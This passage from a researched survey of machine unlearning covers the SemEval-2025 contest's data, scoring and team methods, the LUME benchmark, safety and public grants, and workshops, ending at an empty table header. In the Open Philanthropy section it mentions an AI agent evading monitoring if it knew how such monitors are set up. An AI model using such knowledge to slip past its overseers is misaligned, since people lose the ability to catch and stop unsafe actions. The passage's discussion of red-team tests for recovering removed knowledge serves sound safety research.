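For the stories, the organizers picked a genre, character names and a city at random and used Mixtral, an openly available language model, to write the text. Two of them read every story and removed any that resembled earlier ones. For the second subtask, they gave each invented person a birthday, phone number, email address, home address and US Social Security number, and used Mixtral to turn these into a short biography. The Social Security numbers all begin with 900, a prefix the US government never issues, and each address combines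 a street in one state with a city in another, so no real person's details could leak.

The organizers chose models from OLMo, a family of open language models, because its licence is permissive and its training data is public. This let them check that the data included the Wikipedia biographies. They further trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model on all three collections until both had memorized the texts. Registered teams could download the models and about half of the test questions and passages, a total of 1,366 examples to forget and 1,414 to retain.

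Teams then wrote a program that received a model, a forget set and a retain set, and saved an unlearned model. The organizers ran each program on examples they had kept private. They couldn't publish these examples and ask for finished models, because a team could have cheated by training a fresh OLMo on the retain set alone. Each program had one hour on a machine with eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors. The organizers set this limit by timing a standard method and adding 15 minutes. Since many teams had not been able to test their code on such a machine, the organizers had to modify almost every submission by hand.

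### How the organizers combined the scores

Each unlearned model received three scores between 0 and 1, and its final score was their plain average.

The first, the task aggregate, measures how much the model still knows about the texts. The organizers gave the model the beginning of a document and compared its continuation with the real one using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. If the document continues "She moved to Denver in 1989" and the model writes "She moved to Boston in 1989", five of the six words match and the score is 0.83. The organizers also asked questions such as "What is the birth date of John Smith?" and accepted only the exact answer. Two tests on three subtasks, for both the forget set and the retain set, give 12 numbers. A low number is good on the forget set, so the organizers subtracted those numbers from 1.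 The task aggregate is the harmonic mean of all 12, which is zero if any one of them is zero, so a model that has forgotten nothing or everything scores zero.

The second score comes from membership inference on the Wikipedia biographies. The organizers estimated the chance, again called the AUC, that the model finds a random biography from the forget set less surprising than a similar one it never saw. (MUSE counts in the other direction.) The score is

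1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|.

A membership inference AUC of 0.5 gets a score of 1. An AUC of 1 (too little forgetting) or 0 (too much) gets zero because, as in MUSE, either extreme reveals which examples were in the forget set. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tested four common methods on 258 models and detected forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy from the traces left by unlearning.

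The third score is accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test also used with WMDP. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.494, so perfect unlearning could not bring the final score much above 0.83. The organizers excluded any team whose 7-billion model fell below 0.371, three quarters of the original score. They set no limit for the smaller model, whose accuracy was already close to random guessing before unlearning.

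The result for ZJUKLAB shows how the scores combine. The overview prints the 12 numbers for each leading team, but it has evidently swapped the rows of ZJUKLAB and the third-placed team, YNU. The row labelled YNU has a harmonic mean of 0.944, which is ZJUKLAB's published task aggregate, and the row labelled ZJUKLAB gives YNU's 0.834. With the rows exchanged, ZJUKLAB's numbers are as follows, with those for the forget set already subtracted from 1:

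| | Stories | Personal details | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, continuing the text | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.904 |
| Forget set, questions | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Retain set, continuing the text | 0.896 | 0.981 | 0.749 |
| Retain set, questions | 0.967 | 0.984 | 0.970 |

ZJUKLAB's membership inference score was 0.048 and its MMLU score 0.471, so its final score was (0.944 + 0.048 + 0.471) / 3, or about 0.49 (published as 0.487). With the winner's 0.847 for membership inference, ZJUKLAB would have scored 0.754 and won.

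ZJUKLAB's score of 0.048 could mean an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024. The organizers took it as a sign that the information was still in the model. But one of the two models that ZJUKLAB had combined showed an AUC of 0.022 in the team's own tests, so the final model may instead have forgotten too much. Someone deciding whether to use the method would need to know which is true, because that determines whether the model needs more unlearning or less.

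### What separated good results from bad ones

The table lists the five best-ranked teams on the 7-billion-parameter model, two of the excluded teams, and one team whose program left the model almost unchanged.

| Team | Task aggregate | Membership inference | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| 2. ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
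| 3. YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| 4. Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| 5. ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| Excluded: SHA256 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| Excluded: Cyber for AI | 0 | 0.999 | 0.229 | 0.409 |
| 11. JU-CSE-NLP'25 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.165 |

Apart from the winner, no ranked team scored above 0.256 on membership inference. All six excluded teams scored 0.84 or more, but their models had fallen close to the level of random guessing on MMLU. Hiding the traces of the forget set was therefore easy for a team that accepted severe damage to its model's general abilities. Cyber for AI got an almost perfect membership inference score from a model that failed the task aggregate completely. Without the exclusion rule, it would have placed sixth, ahead of Mr. Snuffleupagus. *Cyber for AI at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Srivasthav P and Garlapati,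 2025) describes the team's aim as balancing forgetting with keeping knowledge, which its result shows was difficult.

Most teams started from one of three existing methods: gradient difference, NPO, or gradient ascent with a penalty for changed answers on the retain set. Gradient difference, which the winning team used, trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set at the same time. It minimizes

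−L_forget + L_retain,

where each L is the model's average error on that set. An error can grow without limit, so the model can always reduce the total by getting even worse on the forget set, until it writes nonsense about everything. The organizers' own run of gradient difference scored 0.243, with a task aggregate of zero.

The winning team, from the National Technical University of Athens, made this method more stable. Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe three main changes:

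1. They split the forget set into small chunks and unlearned them one after another, starting a new round of training for each. On the public data, chunks of 32 examples worked best.
2. After each example to forget, the model trained on a fixed number of examples to retain. Equal numbers of both could make the model collapse, so they used more of the retain set.
3. They left the original weights alone and trained only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This is faster, and it limits how much damage the training can do.

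Their result also depended on how many passes they made through each chunk. Four passes gave an AUC of 0.94 and seven gave 0.29, which score 0.12 and 0.58 under the contest's formula. The best stopping point was somewhere between four and seven passes. A team had to choose the number using the public data and hope that it also suited the private data.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to solve the same problem by averaging. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, they trained one model that forgot too much and another that forgot too little, then merged the changes to their weights. On the public data, the merged model had an AUC of 0.501 and a nearly perfect membership inference score of 0.997. On the private data, the membership inference score fell to 0.048. The team suggested that the two datasets differed. Whatever the cause, a balance found on one forget set did not carry over to another,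 and a company with a stream of deletion requests would face a new forget set each time.

SHA256, from Texas A&M University, had the highest final score on the 7-billion-parameter model but received no award. To find where the model stores facts about people, Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, disturbed its internal signals for a person's name so that it gave the wrong answer, then restored the signals one layer at a time to see where the right answer came back. The lowest six layers mattered most, so they trained only those. On the public data, the model then answered 0.946 of the retained questions correctly, compared with 0.341 when the whole model was trained. On the private data, the task aggregate was excellent, but MMLU accuracy fell to 0.275. Agrawal and Huang attributed this to too many training steps, because they believed the private set was about twice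 as large as the public one. Premptis and colleagues thought it was about the same size as the public training data. The organizers had not told the teams its size, so each team had to guess how much training would be enough.

The team Mr. Snuffleupagus adapted RMU, the WMDP project's method for removing hazardous knowledge, and applied it to three selected layers. Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, report fourth place on both models. On the invented biographies, the 7-billion-parameter model answered no questions correctly about the people it had to forget, but it also got only 17% right on the people it should have remembered. RMU scrambles a model's internal signals for a whole subject, which suits a field like virology. In this task, the people to forget and the people to remember had the same kind of biography, and the method mostly failed to separate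 them.

The fifth-placed team's paper, *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), describes another way to keep the error on the forget set from growing out of control. The team minimized the reciprocal of that error, 1/L, instead of its negative. As L grows, 1/L approaches zero and the pressure to forget fades. The model remained capable, scoring 0.481 on MMLU, but it forgot only about 60% of what it should have and scored zero on membership inference.

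The ranking for the 1-billion-parameter model is less informative. The sixth-place team scored 0.416 despite a task aggregate of zero, because it earned 0.98 on membership inference and no MMLU limit excluded it. AILS-NTUA won again with 0.688, and SHA256 came second with 0.652. Lai and Chen (2025) report in *NEKO at SemEval-2025 Task 4* that their method made the small model forget effectively but had trouble keeping it useful.

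### What the organizers concluded, and where teams disagreed

The organizers concluded in their overview that the task remained open. Even the winning model's MMLU score had dropped from 0.494 to 0.443, and it answered some prompts with nonsense, such as repeating "252525" when asked for an invented woman's birth date. The organizers recommended LoRA because it lets a team train longer and on more retained data within the one-hour limit. They also saw promise in changing only selected layers. They attributed most of the weaker results to forgetting too much or too little.

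Xu and colleagues criticized the contest's measures more strongly, including those that had put them in second place. Their model answered questions about the forget set with "6 6 6 6", probably because the personal details contain so many digits. It gave the same answer when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. On 50 such simple questions, its accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.35, while its MMLU score hardly changed. This is probably because the organizers' MMLU test compares the probabilities of four given answers and doesn't require the model to write one. A model can therefore pass the general-ability test and still be useless in conversation.

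They also pointed out that ROUGE-L would miss an email address leaked in a long answer that shares few words with the expected text. When they ran the membership inference test on the original OLMo, before the organizers' extra training, the AUC was 0.46 instead of 0.5. That model would lose 0.08 on the membership inference score even though it had nothing to forget. This error is small compared with the gap between the winner and everyone else, so it doesn't put first place in doubt.

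The organizers also did not test whether further training, rounding the weights or rephrasing the questions would recover the stories. Xu and colleagues would not have added the further-training test, because they argued that researchers have given unlearning too many goals, including resistance to relearning, and should concentrate on removing data on demand. That position is reasonable for a company that keeps its weights private, but not for one that publishes them.

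### Personal data and copyright in, hazardous knowledge out

The choice of subtasks reflects the problems of a company that trains and sells language models. SemEval warned on the contest's website that a model that repeats creative or private text could cause legal trouble for its developer or vendor. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the organizers' paper on the data, cites the GDPR's right to erasure and lawsuits by the New York Times and by artists. The invented stories stand in for the disputed works, and the invented biographies for customers' details. Teams gave similar reasons for taking part. Agrawal and Huang mentioned requests under the right to be forgotten, and Srivasthav P and Garlapati privacy, ethics and compliance.

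None of the three subtasks concerns hazardous knowledge, although the WMDP benchmark had appeared four months before the announcement. Ramakrishna and colleagues named misinformation and toxic content among the things developers want to remove, and mentioned models' tendency to produce unsafe text, but did not test for any of these. The overview mentions removing a whole ability, such as writing code in a particular programming language, only as an idea for the future.

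The contest may have left out dangerous knowledge for practical reasons. Its scoring requires a list of documents and an exact answer to each question, which is possible for personal details but not for expertise in biology. Giving dangerous texts to anyone who registered would also have been reckless. The contest is therefore good evidence of what Amazon's researchers thought a public unlearning competition should cover, but much weaker evidence of how the company ranked its own risks. It does show that in 2024, after AI-safety researchers had taken up unlearning, a large company could still organize a contest entirely around data protection and copyright.

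The teams had other sponsors. Xu and colleagues thanked the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a programme run by the Chinese company Tencent, and a fund connected with the AI developer Zhipu. Agrawal and Huang used Texas A&M's computers.

### From contest to benchmark: LUME

The organizers turned the contest's data into a public benchmark, LUME ("LLM Unlearning with Multitask Evaluations"). They released a first version in February 2025, just after the results, and published the final one in November in the proceedings of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. The final version contains all 1,387 documents, now with 5,466 test examples. Ramakrishna and colleagues presented LUME as filling gaps in earlier benchmarks. TOFU covers only invented authors, and neither it nor MUSE tests for personal details such as phone numbers. They also objected to MUSE's use of Harry Potter,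 for the same reason Maini and colleagues objected to Microsoft's.

The final version added a model trained only on the retain set, which the contest had lacked. As expected, it answered none of the questions about the forget set, but it still scored about 0.2 when asked to continue the forgotten texts, much as the retrained model did in MUSE. Under the contest's rules, such a model would earn only 0.8 on those tests and a task aggregate of about 0.94. Teams that scored 0.99 on those tests were therefore rewarded for going beyond what retraining achieves.

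Ramakrishna and colleagues also tested the method from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, which had reported a nearly perfect result on TOFU's smallest task. The method uses a small second model to steer the main model's answers. On LUME it preserved general ability, and when asked for an invented woman's Social Security number it gave a similar but wrong one. Membership inference could still detect the forgotten data because the main model's weights had not changed. The other standard methods reduced performance on the retain set or general ability, and two of them caused similar damage to Qwen2.5, a model from a different family. Ramakrishna and colleagues concluded from the contest's best entries that the benchmark can be solved, but that there is considerable room for improvement.

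LUME has the same limitation that Maini and colleagues acknowledged in TOFU, because its models learn the texts only in a short final stage of training. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* makes this criticism of TOFU, MUSE and LUME. The Wikipedia biographies are a partial exception, since OLMo had already seen them in its original training, but the organizers then made the model memorize them far more thoroughly than it otherwise would have.

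## Grants for unlearning from AI-safety philanthropy and governments

Besides company funding and contests, by 2025 unlearning researchers could apply for grants from AI-safety philanthropies and public research agencies. Philanthropies and agencies gave different reasons for supporting unlearning, and at least one research group received money from both.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if it received enough good applications. Applicants had until 15 April to send a 300-word summary. The foundation would then invite the strongest applicants to write a full proposal. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, and could pay for anything from computing to a new research institute.

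"Robust unlearning", meaning forgetting that withstands deliberate attempts to undo it, was one of the 21 areas. The foundation starred eight areas that it was especially eager to fund and put a dagger on three for which it set a high bar. Unlearning was among the ten with no mark, although the other four areas in its group, which covered attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, all had stars. Open Philanthropy advised anyone choosing between several topics to pick a starred one if possible.

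The foundation therefore wanted some unlearning research but was more interested in other work. It cautioned that the list leaned toward subjects its evaluators knew well and did not rank areas by objective importance. Unlearning also appeared within a starred area on practical uses for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Someone who proposed to find where a model stores a fact and remove it there could apply under one of the foundation's preferred areas.

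In a separate guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) gave two examples of how unlearning might make AI safer. The first was that removing a model's knowledge of virology might reduce the danger that language models could enable more people to build biological weapons. The WMDP researchers had pursued the same aim with their grant from Manifund.

The second example involved AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. A company may run software that watches an agent's actions and stops suspicious ones. An agent could evade this monitoring more easily if it knew how AI companies usually set it up, so a developer might remove that knowledge. The possible adversary here is the model itself, whereas privacy, copyright and weapons concern what people might do with a model. The example fits the rest of the call, which was mainly about AI systems that might pursue goals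 nobody gave them.

Open Philanthropy concluded from three research papers that existing unlearning methods "utterly fail" to remove the targeted information. It adopted the test from one of those papers, by Deeb and Roger, as its model for judging new work.

### The eligibility rule

To qualify under the unlearning heading, researchers had to judge their method by whether it removed information so thoroughly that an adversary with the model's weights could not get it back. The adversary in this definition does not already have the removed information. Open Philanthropy recommended Deeb and Roger's procedure as the cleanest way to test this. It relies on a red team, a group that attacks a system in order to find its weaknesses, and works as follows:

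1. The researchers choose a set of facts that the model knows, and apply the unlearning method to all of them.
2. They give the red team the model's weights and some of the removed facts.
3. The red team tries, by any means it likes, to restore the model's ability to answer questions about the other facts, which it has not seen.
4. The researchers test the model on those withheld facts. If it can answer again, the method had not removed them.

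Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of four-option questions about the birth years of 200 obscure people. Two research groups each try to remove all 200 birth years from the model. The red team receives 150 of the birth years, and the other 50 stay secret. Guessing would get 12 or 13 of the 50 questions about the secret years right on average.

| Right answers to the 50 withheld questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After the red team's attempt |
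|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 45 | 13 | 40 |
| Method B | 45 | 15 | 14 |

Method A looks slightly better before the red team's attack but fails after it, because the model regains nearly all its knowledge. Knowing when 150 strangers were born doesn't help anyone work out when the other 50 were born, so the 27 additional right answers must have come from information still in the weights. Method B passes because its scores of 15 and 14 are consistent with guessing, which would produce between about 7 and 18 right answers in 95% of attempts. With only 50 withheld questions, however, the test could easily miss a few surviving facts.

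The reasoning works only if the facts in the two groups are independent. If the 150 included one twin's birth year and the 50 included the other's, the red team could teach the model the answer rather than recover it. A list of unrelated birth years meets this condition, but a subject like virology does not, because some of its facts can be inferred from others.

Method A could instead pass a test that only compares the unlearned model's answers with those of a retrained model. A model retrained without any information about the 200 people would also get about 13 questions right. Method A's model matches it almost exactly, although it still contains the birth years. The red team's attempt reveals the difference, because the same effort would leave the retrained model at about 13.

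The two standards can also disagree the other way round. Suppose the birth years all appear in one reference book, the publisher demands its removal, and the developer retrains the model from scratch without it. This is exact unlearning, the strictest possible response to the request. But if newspapers in the retain set also mention the birth years, the retrained model may still answer 45 of the 50 questions. The developer has met the publisher's request, but a funder who wanted the knowledge gone would count the result as a complete failure.

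If the retain set does not contain the facts, the (ε, δ) definition of approximate unlearning given earlier also covers the red team, because it applies to the whole model and not only to its answers. If ε is 0.1, δ is zero and the red team would succeed against a retrained model 1% of the time by luck, it can succeed against the unlearned model at most 1.1% of the time. The disagreement over Method A arises because practical tests examine answers, and information can remain in a model's weights after it stops appearing in its answers.

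The red-team test does not require retraining the model, so it is practical for large language models. Failing it is strong evidence against an unlearning method, but a method may pass only because the red team was not skilled enough. Membership inference tests have the same weakness.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its definition of unlearning was narrower than the one some researchers use. It chose the stricter test to separate unlearning from training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and to account for people who steal a model's weights. Resistance to relearning is one of the requirements that Xu and colleagues wanted to drop after Amazon's contest.

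A model that passes the test may still have the weakness that Li and colleagues acknowledged in their method, which is that someone who steals the model could try to teach it virology again from good textbooks.

The foundation suggested three projects. Researchers could apply Deeb and Roger's test to existing methods if nobody had yet done so, try to remove facts that a model had inferred from other information, or use interpretability to design a new method that passes the test. The first project would cost relatively little and would show whether the negative findings extended beyond the methods already tested.

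### Two grants worth $1.07 million

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Two grants from the call went to unlearning. Good Ventures' *Michigan State University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* lists $484,000 over two years for Sijia Liu of Michigan State, Shiyu Chang of the University of California, Santa Barbara, Mingyi Hong of the University of Minnesota and three graduate students. Its *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* (2025) lists a two-year grant of $584,108, made in May 2025, for research by Virginia Smith and Steven Wu. Maini and colleagues had earlier built TOFU at Carnegie Mellon.

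The two grants total $1,068,108, about 2.7% of the $40 million Open Philanthropy initially planned to spend. An equal split among its 21 areas would have given each about $1.9 million, so unlearning received a little over half of an equal share. This comparison is rough, because the foundation had said it might spend more than $40 million, but the result is consistent with unlearning not having a star in its list of areas.

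The Michigan State grant, about 45% of the money, went to people with backgrounds in the security of machine learning and in optimization, the mathematics of adjusting a model's weights to reduce its errors. Liu's CV lists his main research areas under "trustworthy" and "scalable" machine learning. They include attacks on models, security, privacy, distributed training and zeroth-order optimization, which improves a system by trying out changes and observing the results. His doctorate was in electrical engineering. He also founded a workshop series on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them, which ran from 2021 to 2024, according to *Sijia Liu*, a profile by the funder Schmidt Sciences. Hong had helped organize Amazon's contest, which focused on personal data and copyright.

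The OptimAI Lab (2025), evidently Hong's group, announced its grant-funded project as "Invariance in LLM Unlearning", with the aim of "advancing optimization foundations". The lab promised theory and algorithms and did not mention weapons or monitoring. "Invariance" presumably refers to forgetting that persists when someone later changes the model, which the eligibility rule requires. Optimization specialists suit this work because the difficulty is finding weights where a little further training does not undo the forgetting.

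This is evidence that a safety donor can get established researchers to work on a safety problem without changing fields. It is weaker evidence that the field's purpose has changed, because the researchers might have studied much the same mathematics with other funding.

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation created by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports a project that Liu leads with Atlas Wang of the University of Texas at Austin and Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* gives the project's title as "Unlearning Sensitive Knowledge in Reasoning Models: From Final Answers to Reasoning Traces". A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. After unlearning, such a model might decline to give a person's address in its answer but still write it in those steps. The researchers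 want to remove sensitive information from both.

Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant to boost AI safety* (2025) reports a two-year grant of $412,500 for work on making AI agents safer. The University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety* reports another, for training models to withstand attacks on their internal signals. Neither grant is for unlearning, but the Oxford project addresses the same worry, that people will use a model to learn how to make weapons. Its approach also resembles one of the areas that had a star in 2025. A donor worried about misuse can therefore fund other approaches instead of unlearning.

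### Public research money

Public agencies funded unlearning years before AI-safety donors did, and for mixed reasons. One early project at Johns Hopkins University ran from September 2018 to August 2020, continuing an older award. Its summary in CPS-VO's *Efficient Repair of Learning Systems via Machine Unlearning* closely follows the method of Cao and Yang, including the use of sums that an operator can update. The project therefore probably continued the National Science Foundation (NSF) grant they had received when Cao was at Lehigh. The researchers wanted to repair systems after an attack, for example by removing the effect of misleading examples from an intrusion detector. The system could also forget examples that an attacker had stolen, so that later attacks could learn nothing about them. The summary describes unlearning as a "last resort" that complements other defences. It does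 not mention any privacy law and describes only the danger to the system and its data.

A more recent NSF grant funds Mengdi Huai of Iowa State University to study the harm that companies may do when they honour the right to be forgotten. According to Iowa State University's *Mengdi Huai Awarded NSF Grant for Machine Unlearning*, she will examine how attackers could use the unlearning process to manipulate a model or extract personal data from it, and then develop defences. Her project extends the earlier finding that someone who compares a model before and after a deletion can learn about the person who requested it.

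Another NSF project concerns models that imitate how people move around a city, which ride-sharing and delivery companies can use for planning. These models learn from GPS records. Because one person's journeys overlap with many other people's, it is hard to isolate what the model learned from that person. In a district with few journeys, removing even one person's records may also make the predictions much worse. The researchers plan to fill such gaps with similar data and to use differential privacy to prove that the forgetting worked. The abstract cites right-to-be-forgotten rules as the reason for the project.

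The University of Arizona project has a much more everyday safety purpose than preventing biological weapons. The university's *NSF CAREER awardee protects AI users from harmful content* describes Xiaolong Ma's plan to make image generators forget how to produce violent or otherwise inappropriate pictures. He wants to protect the public, especially teenagers, from freely available models. His method finds the neurons, the small computing units in a network, that are most active when the model generates such pictures, and disables them. Some neurons also help with harmless pictures, such as photographs of a fashion show. If the same neurons respond to two kinds of harmful material, Ma treats them as probably important for many other subjects and leaves them alone.

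Liu's NSF project covers nearly every reason for unlearning. Michigan State University's *Research Roundup* (2025) reports that he will use $268,000 over four years, with partners at Stanford and Wayne State University, to teach language models to forget harmful or misleading information. The NSF abstract lists private data, copyrighted material and unsafe instructions. In one test case, a system should judge from dating-site conversations whether someone may be dangerous, without keeping the personal details. The project also covers optimization, the parts of a model that store memorized text, and ways to handle forget sets that only approximate the data to be removed.

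The Australian Research Council funds a Monash University project called "Can Machines Unlearn?", led by Dinh Phung. The project aims to develop methods for removing "undesirable artifacts" from AI systems, according to the summary reproduced in CivicGraph's *Can Machines Unlearn?* (2026). Expected uses include protecting users' data in trained models and safeguarding the content that models generate, so this project too combines privacy with safety.

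| Project | Amount | What the model should forget | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa State University | $300,000 | Personal data, without opening the way to attacks | Privacy |
| NSF project on city travel | Up to $175,000 | Individuals' journeys | Privacy |
| Michigan State University | $268,000 | Private, copyrighted and unsafe text | Mixed |
| University of Arizona | $500,000 | Violent or inappropriate images | Safety |
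| Monash University, from CivicGraph | Up to 852,255 Australian dollars | Users' data and undesirable content | Mixed |

The four American awards total $1,243,000, of which 38% went to privacy, 40% to harmful images and 22% to the mixed project. Four awards are too few to show a trend, but they do show that American public money had no single purpose. "Safety" also means something different in the Arizona project than in Open Philanthropy's call, so adding the two together would make the shift away from privacy look more coherent than it is.

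The philanthropic grants are larger per year. Open Philanthropy's two grants together provide about $534,000 a year, while Ma receives $100,000 a year and Liu receives $67,000 a year from the NSF. Liu's share of his philanthropic grant may be no larger than his NSF funding, because he splits $242,000 a year with two other professors. The philanthropic grants will also end sooner, and a doctorate usually takes longer than two years.

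Some public money comes from the states. Jun Huang and his doctoral student ZiHao Ding at South Dakota State University have funding from the state's Board of Regents for a project on "federated unlearning" for mobile robots, described in the university's *Huang uses machine unlearning to make AI trustworthy* (2026). In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their raw data. If one robot has sent misleading updates, or its owner withdraws, the others need a way to remove its influence without retraining the model from scratch. The article also lists undesirable, incorrect and copyrighted material as things a model might need to forget.

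### The UK AI Security Institute and a rival to unlearning

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, does its own research and gives out funding. Open Philanthropy referred applicants to three of the institute's schemes: grants for "systemic" AI safety, rewards for new ways of testing models, and work with universities. None is specifically for unlearning, although unlearning projects might qualify. The institute's clearest involvement with unlearning has been research on how to avoid the need for it.

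In August 2025 the institute worked with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI to publish *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data mentioned earlier in connection with WMDP. Training only on the documents left after filtering is the same as retraining from scratch on the retain set, with the removed documents as the forget set. Filtering therefore directly produces the model that unlearning tries to imitate with less compute.

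*Professor Gal and colleagues make major advance in open-source AI safety*, an article by senior author Yarin Gal's Oxford college, Christ Church, describes models that withstand later "malicious updates". Stephen Casper of the institute told the University of Oxford that a model trained this way "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. Withstanding further training is in one respect a harder standard than Open Philanthropy's rule, because a malicious user can train the model on dangerous texts, whereas the red team under that rule never sees the facts it has to recover.

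These accounts come from the researchers' own institutions, and the study was still a preprint when they appeared. Its central claim is plausible because further training on unrelated text brought the knowledge back in WMDP's unlearned models. If the reference model resists further training and an unlearned model does not, unlearning has not matched the reference model.

If the filter in the example finds only 98% of the dangerous documents, about 1,000 remain in the training data, and if it is too strict, the model loses harmless biology knowledge. A developer also has to decide what is dangerous before paying for training. Filtering may add little cost for a company that is about to train a new model anyway. A company that publishes its weights has the most reason to prefer filtering because, as the University of Oxford notes, nobody can recall such a model after release.

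This weakens the safety case for unlearning more than the privacy case, because developers can list dangerous subjects in advance but can't know which users will later ask for deletion. Someone who accepts the Oxford result could reasonably conclude that donors worried about biological weapons should pay for better filters, and that unlearning should focus on requests that arrive after training. Unlearning would still be useful for safety when developers discover a danger late, or when retraining a large model would cost too much.

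We also can't tell from the institute's part in the study how much it spent. It contributed at least its staff's time, which no list of awards includes as a grant.

### What grant databases miss

Searching grant databases for the word "unlearning" gives an incomplete comparison of safety and privacy funding. The search finds the two Open Philanthropy grants, because Good Ventures put the subject in both titles, but it misses many public awards. A project on auditing models for privacy risks mentions unlearning in its NSF abstract only as one way to repair a model after an audit. One partner near St. Louis has $400,000 for the project from October 2025 to September 2028, according to the NSF record. Rutgers University's *Foundations of Memory Constrained Machine Learning* is a project on how much memory learning requires, and unlearning is one of several settings in its third part. Leaving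 these awards out understates public support for unlearning, but counting them in full would overstate it, and no database records what share of a professor's time went to unlearning.

Papers can reveal other funding, but seldom what it was for. An NSF archive credits *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021), a paper on unlearning algorithms, to two awards whose numbers begin with 18. NSF award numbers normally start with the last two digits of the year, so both projects probably began around 2018, three years before the paper. The agency may have funded general work on learning theory that later turned to unlearning, much as military agencies funded Cao and Yang's first paper.

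Even the amounts are uncertain. The NSF's *From Learning to Forgetting*, Hadi Amiri's project at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, studies how language models keep and lose what they have learned. One database lists $487,997 for the award and another copy of the NSF record lists $341,598, perhaps because the larger figure includes money promised but not yet released. For Liu's language-model project, a copy of the NSF record lists up to $266,000, while his university reports $268,000. The smaller figure may be a partner university's share, in which case the whole project would come to roughly $800,000 if all three universities received about the same.

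Commercial sites that copy official records add errors. CivicGraph presents the Monash project as an open opportunity, with a button for applicants and a closing date in December 2028, although Phung's team already has the money. Philanthropic records have gaps too. The Good Ventures entry for Michigan State has no award date, so a search limited to 2025 would omit it. The entry also assigns the whole sum to one university, although the grant's three leaders work in three states. OptimAI Lab gives the same grant another title, so someone who collected announcements from both laboratories and funders could count it twice. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists "Toward Safe Reasoning: Test-Time Unlearning of Sensitive Knowledge Beyond Final Answers", which may be another title for the project that Liu leads with Wang and Zhang, or a separate project.

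Public and philanthropic money are not always easy to separate. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in the NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme with application deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Classifying its awards by the agency that ran the competition would count donors' money as government money.

American and Australian records also leave out research councils in the EU and the UK, which publish their awards separately. This omission matters when comparing privacy and safety funding, because the right to erasure is European law and European agencies have an obvious reason to support research on it. State grants like Huang's are easy to overlook because a university's news page may be the only convenient place to find them.

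## Workshops and smaller competitions, 2024 to 2026

Funders seldom explain in grant records why they cared about unlearning, but workshop organizers publish their reasons to attract papers. Most organizers of unlearning workshops between 2024 and 2026 cited privacy, often alongside copyright or safety, and one group named hazardous knowledge. Two smaller competitions from these years covered problems that Google's and Amazon's contests had left out. The Genμ organizers tried to trick image generators into drawing what the models were supposed to have unlearned, and teams in SVELA had to work out what a model had unlearned.

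### What the organizers gave as reasons

The "Unlearning and Model Editing" workshop (U&ME) has appeared at three computer-vision conferences. Model editing means making a targeted change to a trained model, so the organizers also accept papers on merging or compressing models. The first announcement, *Unlearning and Model Editing Workshop at ECCV2024* (Vatsa, 2024), listed privacy and regulatory compliance under "Responsible U&ME". OmnAI (2024), a research group in Rome, stressed how hard it is to keep large generative models safe and within the law. According to *2nd Workshop and Challenge on Unlearning and Model Editing* (ICCV, 2025), the organizers of the second edition wanted efficient ways to change a model when someone discovers a safety risk. *The 3rd Workshop and Challenge on Unlearning and Model Editing (U&ME)* (ECCV, 2026) gives only a time and one organizer's name.

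The other workshops in the table are devoted to unlearning. MUGen's *ICML 2025 Workshop on Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* (2025) lists eight organizers, three of them from the Center for AI Safety, which led the work on WMDP. APPIA's *List of Workshops at ECMLPKDD 2025* (2025) gives WIPE-OUT's full name as "Workshop on Innovations, Privacy-preservation, and Evaluations Of machine Unlearning Techniques". Savelli's *CFP* (2026) invited papers for the workshop's second edition. MUV's *Machine Unlearning for Vision* (2026) covers both image-recognition and image-generation models. The table also includes a meeting for data-protection regulators, which Gray and Smith summarized in *Technologist Roundtable* (2025) for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit.

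| Event | Host and date | Organizers | Sponsor, where stated | Words used | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
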